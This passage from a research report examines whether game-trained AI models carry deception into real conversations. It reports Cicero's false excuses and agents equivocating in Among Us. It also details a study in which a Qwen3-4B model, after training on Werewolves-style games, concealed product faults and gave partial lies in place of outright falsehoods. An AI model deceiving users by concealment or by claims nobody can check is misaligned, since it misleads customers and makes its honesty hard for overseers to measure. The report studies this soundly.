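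These contests did not permit deception, since the models had instructions to stay truthful. The researchers also measured misleading claims in the same kinds of task they had used for training. Their results are therefore evidence of escalation, like the growing lies in the penny-jar task, rather than of spillover.

Game-playing models can also mislead without saying anything false. Cicero, a program from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), when Cicero planned to attack a player, it considered honest messages about its plans but rejected them because sending them would put it at a disadvantage, so the player heard nothing. In the next round, Cicero often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". This excuse was false, but Cicero probably learned it by imitating human players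 in its training data, who had written it after a silence, rather than from being rewarded for lying.

Other models show a similar preference for evasion. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that AI agents equivocated more often than they lied outright in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection. The agents equivocated more under social pressure, though it rarely helped them win. A test of spillover that counts only false statements could therefore miss much of the deception that games encourage.

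### Honesty after hidden-role games

One experiment did test honesty outside the games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three games in which some players hide their role. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves kill other players by night and pretend to be villagers by day. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the winning side's messages and moves from 292 games between other models. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the model only on wins and losses, with a penalty for invalid moves. Its win rate on the three games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after 180 reinforcement learning updates.

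The researchers then tested each version in 290 conversations in which it acted as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product. Another AI model played the human and judged the answers. Answers that concealed the problem or equivocated counted as partial lies.

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
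| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods became less common at every stage, falling by 15.9 points (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5) between imitation and the last update. But partial lies replaced them during reinforcement learning, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

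The model's deception inside the games changed in a similar way. When it played a hidden role, the share of its speeches with a statement contradicting its own information about the game fell from 13% after imitation training to 7% after 240 updates. The share accusing a player who was innocent according to that information rose from 22% to 40%. Other players can check a statement against the game record, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion. He and colleagues conclude that training shifted the model toward deception that nobody could refute, and that the same shift appeared in the conversations about products.

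If they are right, deception spilled over from a permitted game to a setting where people expect the truth, although the model did not deceive more often overall. A similar change in the poker player would be to stop inventing taxi fares and start leaving refunds off the claim. The sponsor would find fewer false figures and might wrongly conclude that the player had become more honest.

The experiment can't establish that practising deception caused the shift. The model also played honest roles, in which it learned to share what it knew and vote with its teammates. The researchers did not train a copy on an equally competitive game without deception, so any training on short, strategic messages might have had the same effect. After the imitation stage, the model's replies in the conversations had already shrunk to about half their length, which left less room for false statements. During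 reinforcement learning, it also began to skip about 4% of its turns.

The untrained model already told outright falsehoods in 62% of the conversations, so the results may not apply to a more honest model, such as one that began at 1.8%, as in the log-odds example. The figures also come from one main training run. A second run reached almost the same win rate on the three training games but did much worse on unfamiliar ones (38% against 54%), so its effect on honesty might have differed too.

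The model's gain in deceptive skill was narrower than the change in its style. In hidden roles, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 52% to 74% against its training opponent but left it at 37.5% against an unfamiliar one. In honest roles, it improved against both. The model had apparently learned what deceived one particular opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence that it became better at deceiving in general.

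He and colleagues cite other research in which models improved their reasoning by playing Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, against themselves. This is useful transfer, but it does not show whether those models also became more willing to mislead people.

### Where people are a poor guide

People have reasons, which models lack, to confine their bluffing to the game. A poker player who pads a claim may lose a sponsor, and Huber and Huber found that concern for reputation seemed to play a major part in financial professionals' honesty. A model has no career or reputation of its own to protect, so nothing equivalent discourages spillover unless its training penalises deception outside the game. The surveys in which experienced poker players described themselves as no less honest than beginners therefore offer little reassurance about models, even if the players' answers were accurate.

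Training is also far more intense than human practice. The model trained by He and colleagues played 288 games per update, or 51,840 games over 180 updates. At ten games a day, a person would need about 14 years to play that many. The model's weights also changed directly in response to the results, whereas a person can lose a game and learn nothing from it. The laboratory studies in which people told a few hundred lies can't show the effects of training this intense. However, developers can stop the training, return to an earlier version or train the model on something else, none of which is possible with a person who has already played for 14 years.

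The boundary between a game and real life may be harder for a model to recognise than for a person. A poker player leaves the table and goes home before filling in a form for someone else. A model may receive both the rules of Werewolves and a customer's complaint as text to act on, with only a few words of context to show whether the game is over.

This also makes the test results harder to interpret. The customer with the faulty zip was another AI model playing a part in an invented scenario. If the trained model treated the conversation as one more game, it might not give a real customer the same evasive answers. But if it can't tell a game from a real conversation, it could answer a real customer the same way.
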